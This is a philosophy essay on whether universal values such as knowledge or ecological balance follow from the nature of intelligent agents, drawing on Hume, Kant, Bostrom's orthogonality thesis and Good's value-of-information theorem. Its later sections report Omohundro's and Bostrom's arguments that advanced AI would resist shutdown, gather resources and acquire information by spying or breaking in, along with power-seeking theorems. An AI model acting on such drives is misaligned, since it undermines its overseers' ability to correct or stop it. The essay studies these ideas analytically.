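# Can Universal Values Such as Knowledge or Ecological Balance Be Derived from the Nature of Intelligent Agents?

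## The question and the terms it depends on

A universal value principle is a claim that every intelligent agent, or every society able to last, holds or ought to hold a certain value, whatever its biology or culture. Philosophers have made such claims about morality for centuries, and writers who speculate about life on other planets make them about civilizations. The proposed values include knowledge and ecological balance.

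Allen Tough of the University of Toronto wrote *A Message From Future Generations* (1995) in the voice of people not yet born. He lists four goals that he claims virtually all civilizations in the galaxy share: effective day-to-day functioning, bright prospects for the long-term future, profound knowledge of the world, and mutually beneficial interaction with other civilizations. He allows that the goals do not fit a few civilizations well because they developed in such an unusual direction. Ecological balance is not on the list, though he marks humanity down on the first two goals for environmental damage.

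Tough gives no argument for the list, and a book in this form hardly needs one. The wording does shift, though, between the claim that every civilization has these goals and the claim that civilizations should be judged by them. The chapter's title includes the phrase "shared by every civilization", but Tough then explains "universal" as meaning that the goals are applicable to virtually all civilizations, and uses them to grade humanity from 1 to 10 (8 for knowledge, 3 for long-term prospects). A civilization can be graded on a goal it doesn't have. On the fourth goal, for example, a civilization with no interest in other life is at the bottom of Tough's scale.

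### Agents, ends and means

An agent is a being that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to bring about what it wants. The philosopher Michael Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?* (2018), defines a rational agent slightly more fully, as one with the capacity to form beliefs in light of the evidence, to gain knowledge when well placed to do so, and to realize its desires. These requirements are modest, and Smith's simplest example is a fish. Someone has rigged its surroundings so that food seems to be where there is none. The fish swims to the spot and gets nothing, so its action fails on its own terms, because the fish wanted food.

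A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants as a means to something else. Someone who looks up the last train home values the information instrumentally, and stops caring about it if a friend offers a lift. A railway enthusiast who reads the timetables of lines that closed decades ago wants the same sort of information for its own sake.

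People often confuse this distinction with another. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, which concerns whether a thing has its value in itself or gets it from elsewhere. The enthusiast's interest in old timetables is a fact about the enthusiast and doesn't settle whether knowing about closed railway lines is good in itself. Similarly, proving that every agent wants knowledge as an end would not prove that knowledge is intrinsically good.

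### Four strengths of "must"

"Any intelligent being must value knowledge" can mean at least four things, and different facts would refute each of them.

| Strength of the claim | Applied to knowledge | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the concept of an agent | A being that did not value knowledge would not count as an agent | One possible agent that does not value it |
| Required by reason | An agent that does not value knowledge is making a mistake | An agent that does not value it and reasons faultlessly |
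| Likely for most agents | Most agents, with most goals, seek knowledge | A wide range of agents with no use for it |
| Found in whatever survives | Agents or societies that last value knowledge | Lasting ones that do not |

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The fish's beliefs, if that is the right word, must be accurate to guide it reliably to food, and Smith takes this standard to be internal to action. The fish wants to eat, but it has no desire to know anything. The concept of an agent provides a standard for beliefs here, but establishing a desire to meet that standard requires a further argument.

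What reason requires of agents is also distinct from what they are likely to do. Immanuel Kant remarks that reason can demand pure honesty in friendship of everyone even if there has never been a single honest friend. If he is right, we can't refute a requirement of reason by surveying agents, or use one to predict what the survey would find. Likewise, a goal that most agents share may not be required of them. Most agents might seek knowledge because it is useful to them, but a reader who avoids learning how a detective novel ends would still be making no mistake.

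If astronomers found a hundred civilizations, each more than a million years old and each with a great archive, that would be strong evidence for the fourth claim, about survival. It would not show that a civilization without an archive reasons badly, since that civilization might have preferred a short, splendid life. It would also be poor evidence about civilizations in general, because the count would leave out those that perished. And the archives might be tools, which their owners would give up if something else did the same job with fewer resources.

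### Whose knowledge, and which balance

An agent can value its own knowledge without valuing knowledge wherever it occurs. A traveller wants to know when the last train leaves but has little interest in whether a stranger across town knows it, and a card player who wants to know what the others hold would much rather they didn't know what she holds. Valuing knowledge wherever it occurs is a much larger commitment, and Tough's third goal includes it. Tough asks how well a civilization protects its store of knowledge from the worst catastrophes, so that if the civilization dies out, some later species might still find what it knew. The dead civilization would get no use out of this, so any argument that starts from what knowledge does for the knower needs an extra step to reach Tough's goal. Smith treats it as a separate question whether an ideal agent's concern for its own capacity to know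 would extend to other agents.

"Ecological balance" has an even wider range of meanings. It can mean that a society takes fish, timber or water no faster than nature renews them. It can mean that a society keeps ecosystems stable, with much the same species and processes from one century to the next. It can also mean that people value ecosystems for their own sake.

A society can satisfy one reading of ecological balance and fail another. If it cuts down an old forest and replants the land with a single fast-growing species, it may be able to harvest indefinitely without outpacing regrowth, even though the old ecosystem is gone. People who love a wild forest for its own sake may refuse to hold it steady because fires and storms are part of what makes it wild. Conduct is also different from values. A small band with simple tools may use resources no faster than they regenerate merely because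 it can't take more.

Tough's book has elements of more than one reading of ecological balance. It asks people to value plants and animals for their own sake. It also warns against major depletions that would harm the next few generations. This warning is closer to the idea of using resources no faster than they regenerate, but it is looser, since Tough accepts that people will use up some irreplaceable resources and asks them to compensate with better technology, institutions and knowledge.

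The third reading has defenders in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, some find intrinsic value in untouched wilderness and in certain animal species. Korsgaard's point is relevant here too, and *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness* (Green, 1996) applies it to the common environmentalist claim that there are intrinsic values in nature. But even if nature has value in itself, it could be false that every lasting society treats nature as an end.

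### Hume and Kant on reason and ends

Whether reason can require a final value of anyone is a dispute that goes back at least to David Hume (1711–1776) and Kant (1724–1804).

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume divides reasoning into two kinds, one about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and the other about causes and effects. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will pay a debt, but the wish to pay it does not come from the arithmetic. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another will not move someone who is indifferent to both. Hume concludes that reason alone never starts an action. He thinks it follows that reason cannot oppose a passion, since only a contrary impulse could do that.

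Hume's second argument is that passions such as anger and thirst cannot conflict with the truth because, unlike beliefs, they do not represent the world as being a certain way. People can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads someone to choose means that will not achieve the end, and even then the fault lies in the judgment. Hume accepts the extreme consequence that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

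In *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, Hume explains people's love of truth as a fact about human nature. He argues that people do not want mathematical truth merely as truth, because a pair of compasses can establish an equality as surely as a proof can, and simple sums give hardly any pleasure even though they are as certain as advanced algebra. The enjoyment comes mainly from exercising the mind, with some help from the thought that the result matters. Hume compares this to hunting, where a rich man who enjoys going after partridges takes no satisfaction in shooting crows. A creature with a different nature might not love truth at all, and it would not be making a mistake. Hume's view still leaves room for one universal principle, which is that any agent that wants something has some stake in the truth about means, because it can be wrong about how to get what it wants.

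In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant holds that a moral law must be absolutely necessary, so the command not to lie binds all rational beings, not just humans. He therefore looks for the law's basis in the concept of a rational being as such, rather than in human nature or anyone's circumstances. He thought feelings were too contingent to provide that basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, he objected that if morality rested on feeling, God could have made people so that vice gave them the calm approval they now get from virtue.

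The two largely agree about means. Kant's hypothetical imperatives tell an agent how to achieve an end, whatever that end is. As hypothetical imperatives, a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth. An agent who wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power, so far as reason governs the will. Kant adds a categorical imperative, which holds whatever the agent happens to want: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to be a universal law. According to *Kant's Moral Philosophy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant grounds this imperative in the claim that a rational will must regard itself as free, meaning that it is the author of the law that binds it.

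This is a claim about what reason requires, and Kant expects human beings, with all their inclinations, to fall short of it. In the *Groundwork*, he also makes a claim about what agents actually want, which is that every dependent rational being has happiness as an end. That claim gives little support to knowledge as a universal value. Kant argues that nobody can say with certainty what would make them happy, and that someone who wishes for great insight may only come to see more sharply the evils they cannot avoid.

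Humeans and Kantians disagree about whether reason requires anything beyond getting the facts right and fitting means to ends. On Hume's view, as Smith describes it, we can fault agents for misrepresenting the world, mishandling evidence, letting a weaker desire win over a stronger one, or failing to use the self-control they have. None of these is a fault in a final desire itself, so on this view a final desire to harm people is as immune to rational criticism as a taste for some flavour of ice cream. A Kantian has to identify a further fault. Smith thinks there is one, and tries to derive it from the idea of an agent that has its capacities to the fullest degree.

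### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states a view about artificial agents that is similar to Hume's. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could in principle be extremely intelligent and have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

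Hume's view of motivation supports the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, an intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom's thesis is also compatible with a Kantian view of rationality, since a being could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty full rationality requires. A Kantian can therefore accept that the sand-counter is possible and call it irrational.

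In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower version. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent at all. A goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He points out that anyone who denies even this must hold that for some such goal no efficient agent could exist, and that a society with vast resources and a million years would fail to design one.

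Armstrong's exceptions to the thesis include a final desire to be stupid, and probably a desire for complete ignorance, but not indifference to knowledge as an end. The sand-counter will want facts about sand, and may want many other facts that bear on the counting, without wanting any of them for their own sake. So if the thesis is true, an agent can be intelligent without valuing knowledge as an end. This doesn't rule out the other three strengths of the claim, or the claim that nearly all agents want knowledge as a means, which Bostrom himself defends as a case of convergent instrumental value.

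### What "culture-free" requires

A principle is culture-free if it holds whatever the agent's upbringing, society, language or species. Wide acceptance is not enough, as several examples in Smith's lecture illustrate. A club's rules bind its members and reflect their interests. A state's laws apply to more people but still depend on the interests of some group within it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 covers all of humanity, but Smith still considers it idiosyncratic because its content reflects the interests of the states that voted for it. It also does not apply to extraterrestrials. A culture-free standpoint would apply to all possible rational agents simply because they are rational, and its content would not depend on any group's interests.

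Such a principle and the reason for it must stay constant, but the conduct it calls for can differ from place to place. Smith notes that a ban on harming others forbids punching human beings but may permit punching creatures that fists cannot damage.

The terms of a principle can also carry a culture's assumptions, even when the principle's stated justification mentions no culture. Kant argues that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all its faculties, because they serve all kinds of possible aims. Nothing in that premise is specific to Europe. But his example of people who let their talents rust and devote their lives to idleness and enjoyment is the South Sea Islanders, though their ancestors had found and settled the Pacific islands by navigating across open ocean.

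## Why information helps with almost any goal

Kant argued that we should develop our faculties because they serve all kinds of possible aims. Decision theory has a more exact version of this argument. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, whatever its goal, an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. This is probably the strongest support for the claim that every agent has some reason to want information.

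Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything a bettor knows about the race. Ayer was attacking the theory that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some body of evidence. On that theory both probabilities are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone should bet using the second. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the answer back well before Good. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a version in 1931, Frank Ramsey proved one in notes he left unpublished, and Leonard Savage included another in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

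### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about agents that maximize expected utility. An agent's utilities are numbers that represent how much it wants each possible outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. Utilities can represent any kind of want, including wanting sand to be counted accurately.

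Suppose the agent has to choose one of several acts $A_j$, and how well each turns out depends on which of several hypotheses $H_i$ is true. Write $u_{ij}$ for the utility of act $A_j$ if $H_i$ is true. An agent that chooses now picks the act with the highest expected utility, and expects to get

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

Now suppose it can first make a free observation, which will have exactly one of the results $E_k$. After seeing $E_k$, the agent replaces its old probability for each hypothesis with $P(H_i \mid E_k)$, the probability it already gave to $H_i$ on the supposition that $E_k$ is true. (Philosophers call this conditionalization.) It then picks whichever act has become the best one. Before looking, it expects this procedure to yield

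$$V_{\text{learn}} = \sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij}.$$

Good's theorem is that $V_{\text{learn}} \geq V_{\text{now}}$. The difference is the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses.

For the proof, let $g(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i \,\&\, E_k)\,u_{ij}$. This is the part of act $A_j$'s expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is $E_k$. Adding these parts over all the results gives the whole expected utility of $A_j$, so

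$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_j \sum_k g(j,k) \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{learn}} = \sum_k \max_j g(j,k).$$

An agent that learns before choosing can pick the best act for each result, instead of one act for all of them. If $A^*$ is the best act to choose now, then for each result, the best act given that result does at least as well as $A^*$. Adding up over the results gives a total of at least $V_{\text{now}}$, the value $A^*$ achieves. The total is strictly greater whenever the agent thinks it might get a result after which $A^*$ would no longer be the best choice.

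In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants to maximize its citizens' total income. The government can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that works best there. The second policy can't produce a lower total, because any state where the uniform regime works best can keep it.

### A prize in one of two boxes

A prize is in box A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in box B, and the agent may open one box. If it chooses now, it opens A and wins 60% of the time. It can instead first run a free test that points to one of the boxes. The table gives the probability of each combination of prize location and test result for two such tests.

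| | Test right 80% of the time | Test right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prize in A, test points to A | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Prize in A, test points to B | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Prize in B, test points to A | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Prize in B, test points to B | 0.32 | 0.22 |

With the better test, the agent should open whichever box the test indicates, and it wins with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8. In 12% of cases, the agent would have won by opening A but opens B because the test is wrong. In another 32%, the test correctly moves it from A to B, so the net gain is 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.2.

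The weaker test changes the agent's probabilities but never its choice. When the test points to B, the chance that the prize is in A falls from 60% to about 55%, so A is still the better bet. The agent opens A whatever the result and wins 60% of the time, as it would have without the test. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves more generally that information has zero value if the agent is certain that the act it would have chosen without the information will still be optimal after receiving it.

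A single test in this example is useful only if it is right more than 60% of the time or less than 40% of the time. A test that is right 20% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, provided the agent knows this and does the opposite of what the test indicates. Tests that are useless alone can also be useful together. Two independent 55% tests that both point to B aren't quite enough to make the agent switch, but if three do, the chance that the prize is there rises to about 55%. Switching in that case raises the agent's overall chance of winning from 0.6 to about 0.612.

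Most tests cost something. If the prize is worth 100 units of utility, the 80% test is worth 20 units, and the agent should decline it if it costs more. A perfect test would be worth 40. A less accurate test can be the better choice, because one that is right 70% of the time and costs 5 units leaves a net gain of 5, while the 80% test at a cost of 18 leaves only 2. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) likewise subtracts all costs from the benefit of the evidence. He adds that the alternative to gathering evidence may be something unrelated, such as making a sandwich, and that an agent can compare the two on the same scale.

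All of these gains are expected gains, calculated from the agent's own probabilities. If the agent believes that a test is right 80% of the time when it is really right only 20% of the time, it will follow the test and win one time in five. According to Torsell, Hosiasson's paper contains two arguments. In the first, she assumes that a bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies of events, and concludes that the better-informed bettor really does gain at least as much. In the second, she drops that assumption and draws a conclusion only about expected gains. Good's theorem is like the second argument, so it doesn't show by itself that agents who seek information actually do better or are likelier to survive.

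### When looking does more than inform

The theorem assumes that an observation changes the agent's beliefs and nothing else that matters to the decision. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms illustrates this assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it early to check that it is dry, and so uses up the match he needed.

An observation can also hurt the observer by changing how other people act. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy exactly one of their fields, and think each field equally likely to be the one. An intact field yields 100 sacks of grain, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they get. If they agree in advance to split the harvest equally, each gets 50 sacks and a utility of about 7.1. Otherwise, each has an even chance of 100 sacks or none, for an expected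 utility of 5. Now suppose the first farmer reads a reliable forecast before they agree, and the second farmer knows this. The first farmer will want to share only if the forecast says his own field will flood, so the second farmer takes any offer as a sign that hers is safe, and refuses. The free forecast has lowered the first farmer's expected utility from 7.1 to 5. If he had read it in secret, his expected utility would have risen to about 8.5.

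According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the guarantee fails in games because an agent's actions can change the probabilities of the relevant states of the world. For the farmer, the relevant state is whether the neighbour will agree to share.

Information can also be worth a great deal to one agent and nothing to a group. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes identical traders who own claims to corn. Each has 100 units now and will have either 200 or 80 next year, depending on which of two states occurs. The first state has a probability of 0.6. If one trader secretly learns that it is coming, that trader can sell claims to corn in the other state at the old price, knowing they are worthless, and buy 133 more units of the corn that will arrive. Across both states the trader might learn of, the prospect of secret knowledge raises the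 trader's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns which state is coming, nobody will buy the worthless claims, so all the traders keep the corn they already had and expected utility remains 9.54.

Hirshleifer concludes that in a world of pure exchange the community should pay nothing for the forecast, even though each trader would pay for private access to it. Like the card player, the trader profits from knowing what the others don't. The forecast becomes useful to everyone once people can also invest, since they can then produce corn to suit the coming conditions.

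Some agents care about their own beliefs directly. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts a case of this kind from earlier work on free evidence. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first look up who the novel's villain is. If the novel is worth 10 units unspoilt and 3 spoilt, and the biography is worth 6, a reader who looks will switch to the biography and lose 4 units.

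A defender of the theorem can answer that the information was not free, because the agent lost the suspense. This is reasonable, but it means that information is also not free whenever the agent dislikes knowing it. An agent with a strong final desire to remain ignorant of something could then refuse to learn it, however useful it might be, and still comply with the theorem. The theorem does not rule out even a desire for complete ignorance, which Armstrong considers a probable exception to the orthogonality thesis.

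### An agent that distrusts its later self

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem as the claim that a Bayesian agent, meaning one that updates by conditionalization, trusts a more informed version of itself. Some agents have good reason not to. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that a worm in his brain will soon make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals, and a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and then picks the worst available act. Neither should expect to benefit from looking at the evidence. The theorem doesn't apply to them because its proof assumes that the agent is certain it will update and choose well afterwards.

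A more familiar reason for distrust is temptation. Suppose an agent gives everything in the future half the weight it gives the present. Tomorrow it can smoke a cigarette that brings 10 units of pleasure and later does either 12 or 40 units of harm, with equal probability. Today the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so the agent weighs them equally and would rather not smoke, whether the harm is 12 or 40. Tomorrow the pleasure will be in the present and get full weight, while the harm will still get half.

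If the agent stays ignorant, its later self will expect a harm of 26, count it as 13, and abstain. If the agent learns that the harm is 12, its later self will count it as 6 and smoke. If the agent learns that the harm is 40, its later self will abstain, as it would have without the information. So the free information can only lead the later self to smoke a cigarette that today's agent doesn't want it to smoke.

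Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse a richer model of this kind, where an agent can sample free evidence about how much a good will harm its future welfare. They find that an agent that cannot bind its later choices may stop sampling before it knows the answer. In the cigarette case only the earlier self gains from ignorance, but in this model strategic ignorance leaves the agent's successive selves better off than complete learning would. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* found similar behaviour in an experiment with restaurant-style meals, where 58% of subjects chose to ignore free information about calories, which led those at risk to eat significantly more. The proposed explanation combines the pull of the present with a wish to avoid guilt, so some of these subjects may have wanted an excuse more than discipline.

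Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which the later self has no weakness of will and updates correctly on what it sees. A clock has no markings, and its hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells the observer the hand's position only to within one place either way. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so her evidence favours an even number when the truth is odd, and vice versa. Suppose that bets on odd and on even each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if they win. Without looking, she would buy neither bet, since each has a 50% chance of winning, but after looking she is certain to buy the one that loses.

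Ahmed and Salow argue that she can't work out the hand's true position from the evidence she has received, because a glance doesn't tell her exactly what that evidence is. They admit that this account of inexact perception is open to dispute. Good's proof avoids the problem by assuming that the possible results are mutually exclusive and that the agent learns which one is true.

### Agents that do not maximize expected utility

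The theorem still applies to agents with ordinary caution about money. An agent for whom a second million adds less utility than the first will avoid many gambles and still maximize expected utility. The theorem can fail for agents whose attitude to risk doesn't fit that framework. Pettigrew discusses the best-known example, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. An agent holds one of 100 tickets in a lottery and faces two separate choices, the first between A and B and the second between C and D.

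| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| B | £1m | nothing | £5m |
| C | nothing | £1m | £1m |
| D | nothing | nothing | £5m |

Allais claimed that many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees £1m, but prefer D to C, because neither guarantees anything and the chance of £5m is worth an extra 1% risk of getting nothing. Suppose such a person can find out for free, before choosing, whether the ticket is among the first 89. If it is, the options within each pair pay the same. If it isn't, both choices are between a sure £1m and a ten in eleven chance of £5m. If the person would then take the sure £1m, finding out first in the choice between C and D amounts to choosing C, though they prefer D. If they would take the gamble, finding out first in the choice between A and B amounts to choosing B, though they prefer A. Either way, the person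 would pay not to be told in one of the two choices.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proves that any agent that violates a condition called independence will face some choice in which it declines free information. Suppose an agent prefers one lottery to another. Independence requires it to keep this preference when a die decides whether it gets the lottery it chose or a third lottery that is the same whichever it chose. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that declining free information can be instrumentally rational when the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the possible gains from evidence that isn't misleading. The example of the two boxes is too simple to produce such a case, because it has only one prize, and any agent that prefers a better chance of winning will accept the 80% test.

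Wakker draws the opposite conclusion. He wants a theory of rational choice in which agents always welcome free information, and he counts aversion to it against the alternatives to expected utility. He concedes that his argument may look circular, and that it can be read as a proposal about how to set up decision theory. The circularity is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to derive a universal value. If we call agents rational only when they welcome free information, then "every rational agent welcomes free information" is true by definition, not derived from the nature of agents.

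Agents with imprecise probabilities can also prefer ignorance. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent may use the whole range of probabilities for drawing black, from zero to two thirds, instead of a single value. One rule for such agents, called Γ-maximin, is to choose the act with the highest worst-case expected value. The agent must choose between two bets with the same prize. The first wins if the ball drawn is yellow or black, and the second wins if it is yellow or red. The first bet has a chance of exactly two thirds, while the second could have a chance as low as one third, so the agent takes the first.

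Suppose the agent can find out beforehand whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least a third and the chance of black might be zero, so the agent will bet on red. Looking therefore commits it to the yellow-or-red bet it just turned down. The agent would pay to avoid the information, even though it doesn't dislike knowing things.

The theorem does not hold for every agent that maximizes some kind of expected utility. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem, where a good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the closed box alone or with a visible thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, so it favours taking only the closed box. If the predictor offers a peek inside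 first, an evidential agent will refuse. It knows that once it has seen the contents it will take the thousand dollars as well, and it regards this as evidence that the closed box is empty. Pettigrew reports a 2024 proof by Michael Nielsen that, within a broad family of theories that includes evidential decision theory, only agents who follow a certain type of causal decision theory always value free evidence.

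### What the agent has reason to want

The proof doesn't depend on what the utilities are for. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) notes that maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. The sand-counter has the same kind of reason to gather information before choosing as Kant's physician and poisoner do. To that extent the reason doesn't depend on culture, but it applies only to agents that meet the theorem's conditions, and Wakker's result suggests that many possible agents don't. The theorem doesn't show whether those agents are irrational.

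An agent that meets the conditions has a reason to want information that is relevant and not too hard to get. This may cover a wide range of facts, because agents rarely know what they will have to decide later, and almost any fact could turn out to be useful. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds for an agent that is unsure which decision it will face, as long as it takes into account which one it turns out to face. A long and unpredictable future is a reason to build up a broad stock of knowledge, if storing it takes few resources. Each item's value still comes from the chance that it will change what the agent does. After the agent has opened a box, it can throw the test result away if it will never face a similar choice.

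Graham Oddie proved a companion theorem in 1997, also presented by Pettigrew, that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's beliefs and often raises it. This comes closer to supporting knowledge as an end, but it gives a reason to gather evidence only to agents that already value accuracy for its own sake.

Good's theorem may not give an agent a reason to know things. Ahmed and Salow conclude from their counterexamples that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing so. In the box example, the agent could connect the 80% test to a machine that opens whichever box the test indicates. The machine would win the prize 80% of the time, as often as an agent that read the result, and the agent would never need to learn the result.

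## How many possible agents share the same means

Good's theorem assumes that an agent gives up nothing to get evidence, but seeking evidence usually means giving up something else. Whether most agents would still seek knowledge depends on what they want and on how we count them. Most work on this question comes from people trying to predict what an artificial agent will do without knowing its goals.

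### From any goal to the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defines as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Better algorithms would help it in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. A careless change could alter its goal, so it also has a reason to study its own workings and make its goal explicit. It can't play when it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, adds that such systems will try to acquire information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

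*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces each drive to a conditional. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and having more resources helps you do it, then you should try to get more resources. The second condition, that more resources help, is a factual claim about a goal and a situation, and someone has to check it for each goal. It is plausible for chess, but less so for an agent that only wants to sit still for the next hour.

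Omohundro also argues that agents will come to maximize expected utility. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors can exploit such a pattern, so markets and natural selection tend to remove it, and a machine that can redesign itself has a reason to remove even flaws nobody has exploited yet. Bostrom doubts that this pressure is general. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

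Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same means, because these would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He includes information under cognitive enhancement, but argues that its usefulness is limited. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. Learning also takes time and storage space that the agent may want for other things. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself for life. Once attached, it has less need to process information and digests part of its brain. Bostrom expects a very strong desire for cognitive enhancement only when an agent has nearly unlimited ambitions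 and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

Ecological balance is not on either list, and the desire for resources works against it. Bostrom argues that a very wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligence without rivals to expand through space for as long as physics allows. This holds even if it cares only about its home planet, because it could use material from elsewhere to build defences for the planet or computers to plan how best to run it. Omohundro's agents have a reason not to waste anything, but efficiency doesn't limit how much they use, so an agent that gets more out of each tree may still cut down the forest.

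### Counting outcomes

These arguments say that a means is useful for "almost any" goal. To make that exact, we need some way of counting goals.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a room with a single book, and the other leads to a library with three others. The agent has time to read one book. We know nothing about its tastes, so we treat its utilities for the four books as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. A tie then has probability zero, and each book is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the favourite is in the library with probability 3/4. In general, if one door leads to $m$ outcomes and the other to $k$ different outcomes, the best outcome is behind the first door with probability $m/(m+k)$ for any continuous distribution.

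The library has this advantage only because the agent can choose what to read there. If a librarian hands out one of the three books at random, going in is worth the average of their utilities. When the distribution is symmetric, that average is as likely to be below the utility of the single book as above it, so the probability falls to one half. It also falls to one half if the three books are so alike that any agent would value them equally.

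An entrance fee makes a difference too. If each utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the library charges a fee of $c$, the agent prefers the library with probability

$$\tfrac{3}{4} - c + \tfrac{c^4}{4}.$$

A fee of 0.25 lowers the share of agents that would pay for more options to about half, though most would still find the extra options useful.

The probability also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the book in the room is a collection of nine stories, the books in the library are novels, and the agent has time for one story or one novel. If we count texts instead of books, there are nine outcomes behind the first door and three behind the second, so the agent prefers the library only one time in four. If we count only which door the agent goes through, the probability is one half. The building and its contents are the same in all three calculations.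 We could pick the right description if we knew which differences the agent cares about, but the calculation assumes we know nothing about its preferences.

### Swapping the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the first formal theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published in 2021). Their agent moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and tries to maximize the total, possibly giving later rewards less weight. They start with any goal and consider every way of swapping its rewards among the states, so they don't have to pick one distribution over goals. For instance, rewards of 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to three states in six ways. They say a claim holds for "most" goals if, within every such family, it is true for at least as many goals as it is false for.

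The central proof assumes that for everything the agent could do after going left, there is a matching thing it could do after going right. Exchanging the rewards of the matching states turns any goal that made left the better choice into one that makes right the better choice, and it never turns two different goals into the same one. The goals that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right. If going right also opens up something extra that could be uniquely best, then in some families of goals, more favour right than left.

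The proof requires this symmetry in the environment, and Turner and colleagues concede that irregular chance events can make this requirement hard to meet. The symmetry often holds where an agent can die. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in a single final state, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning long-run rewards to those states therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's scoring system.

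The same reasoning applies to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Most goals favour not breaking the vase immediately, since the robot could still break it later but couldn't put it back together. Similarly, an old forest can be cut down later but can't be put back once it is gone. This is the closest the counting argument comes to supporting conservation, but it supports only delay, since an agent that leaves the forest alone until it needs the timber still behaves as the theorem predicts.

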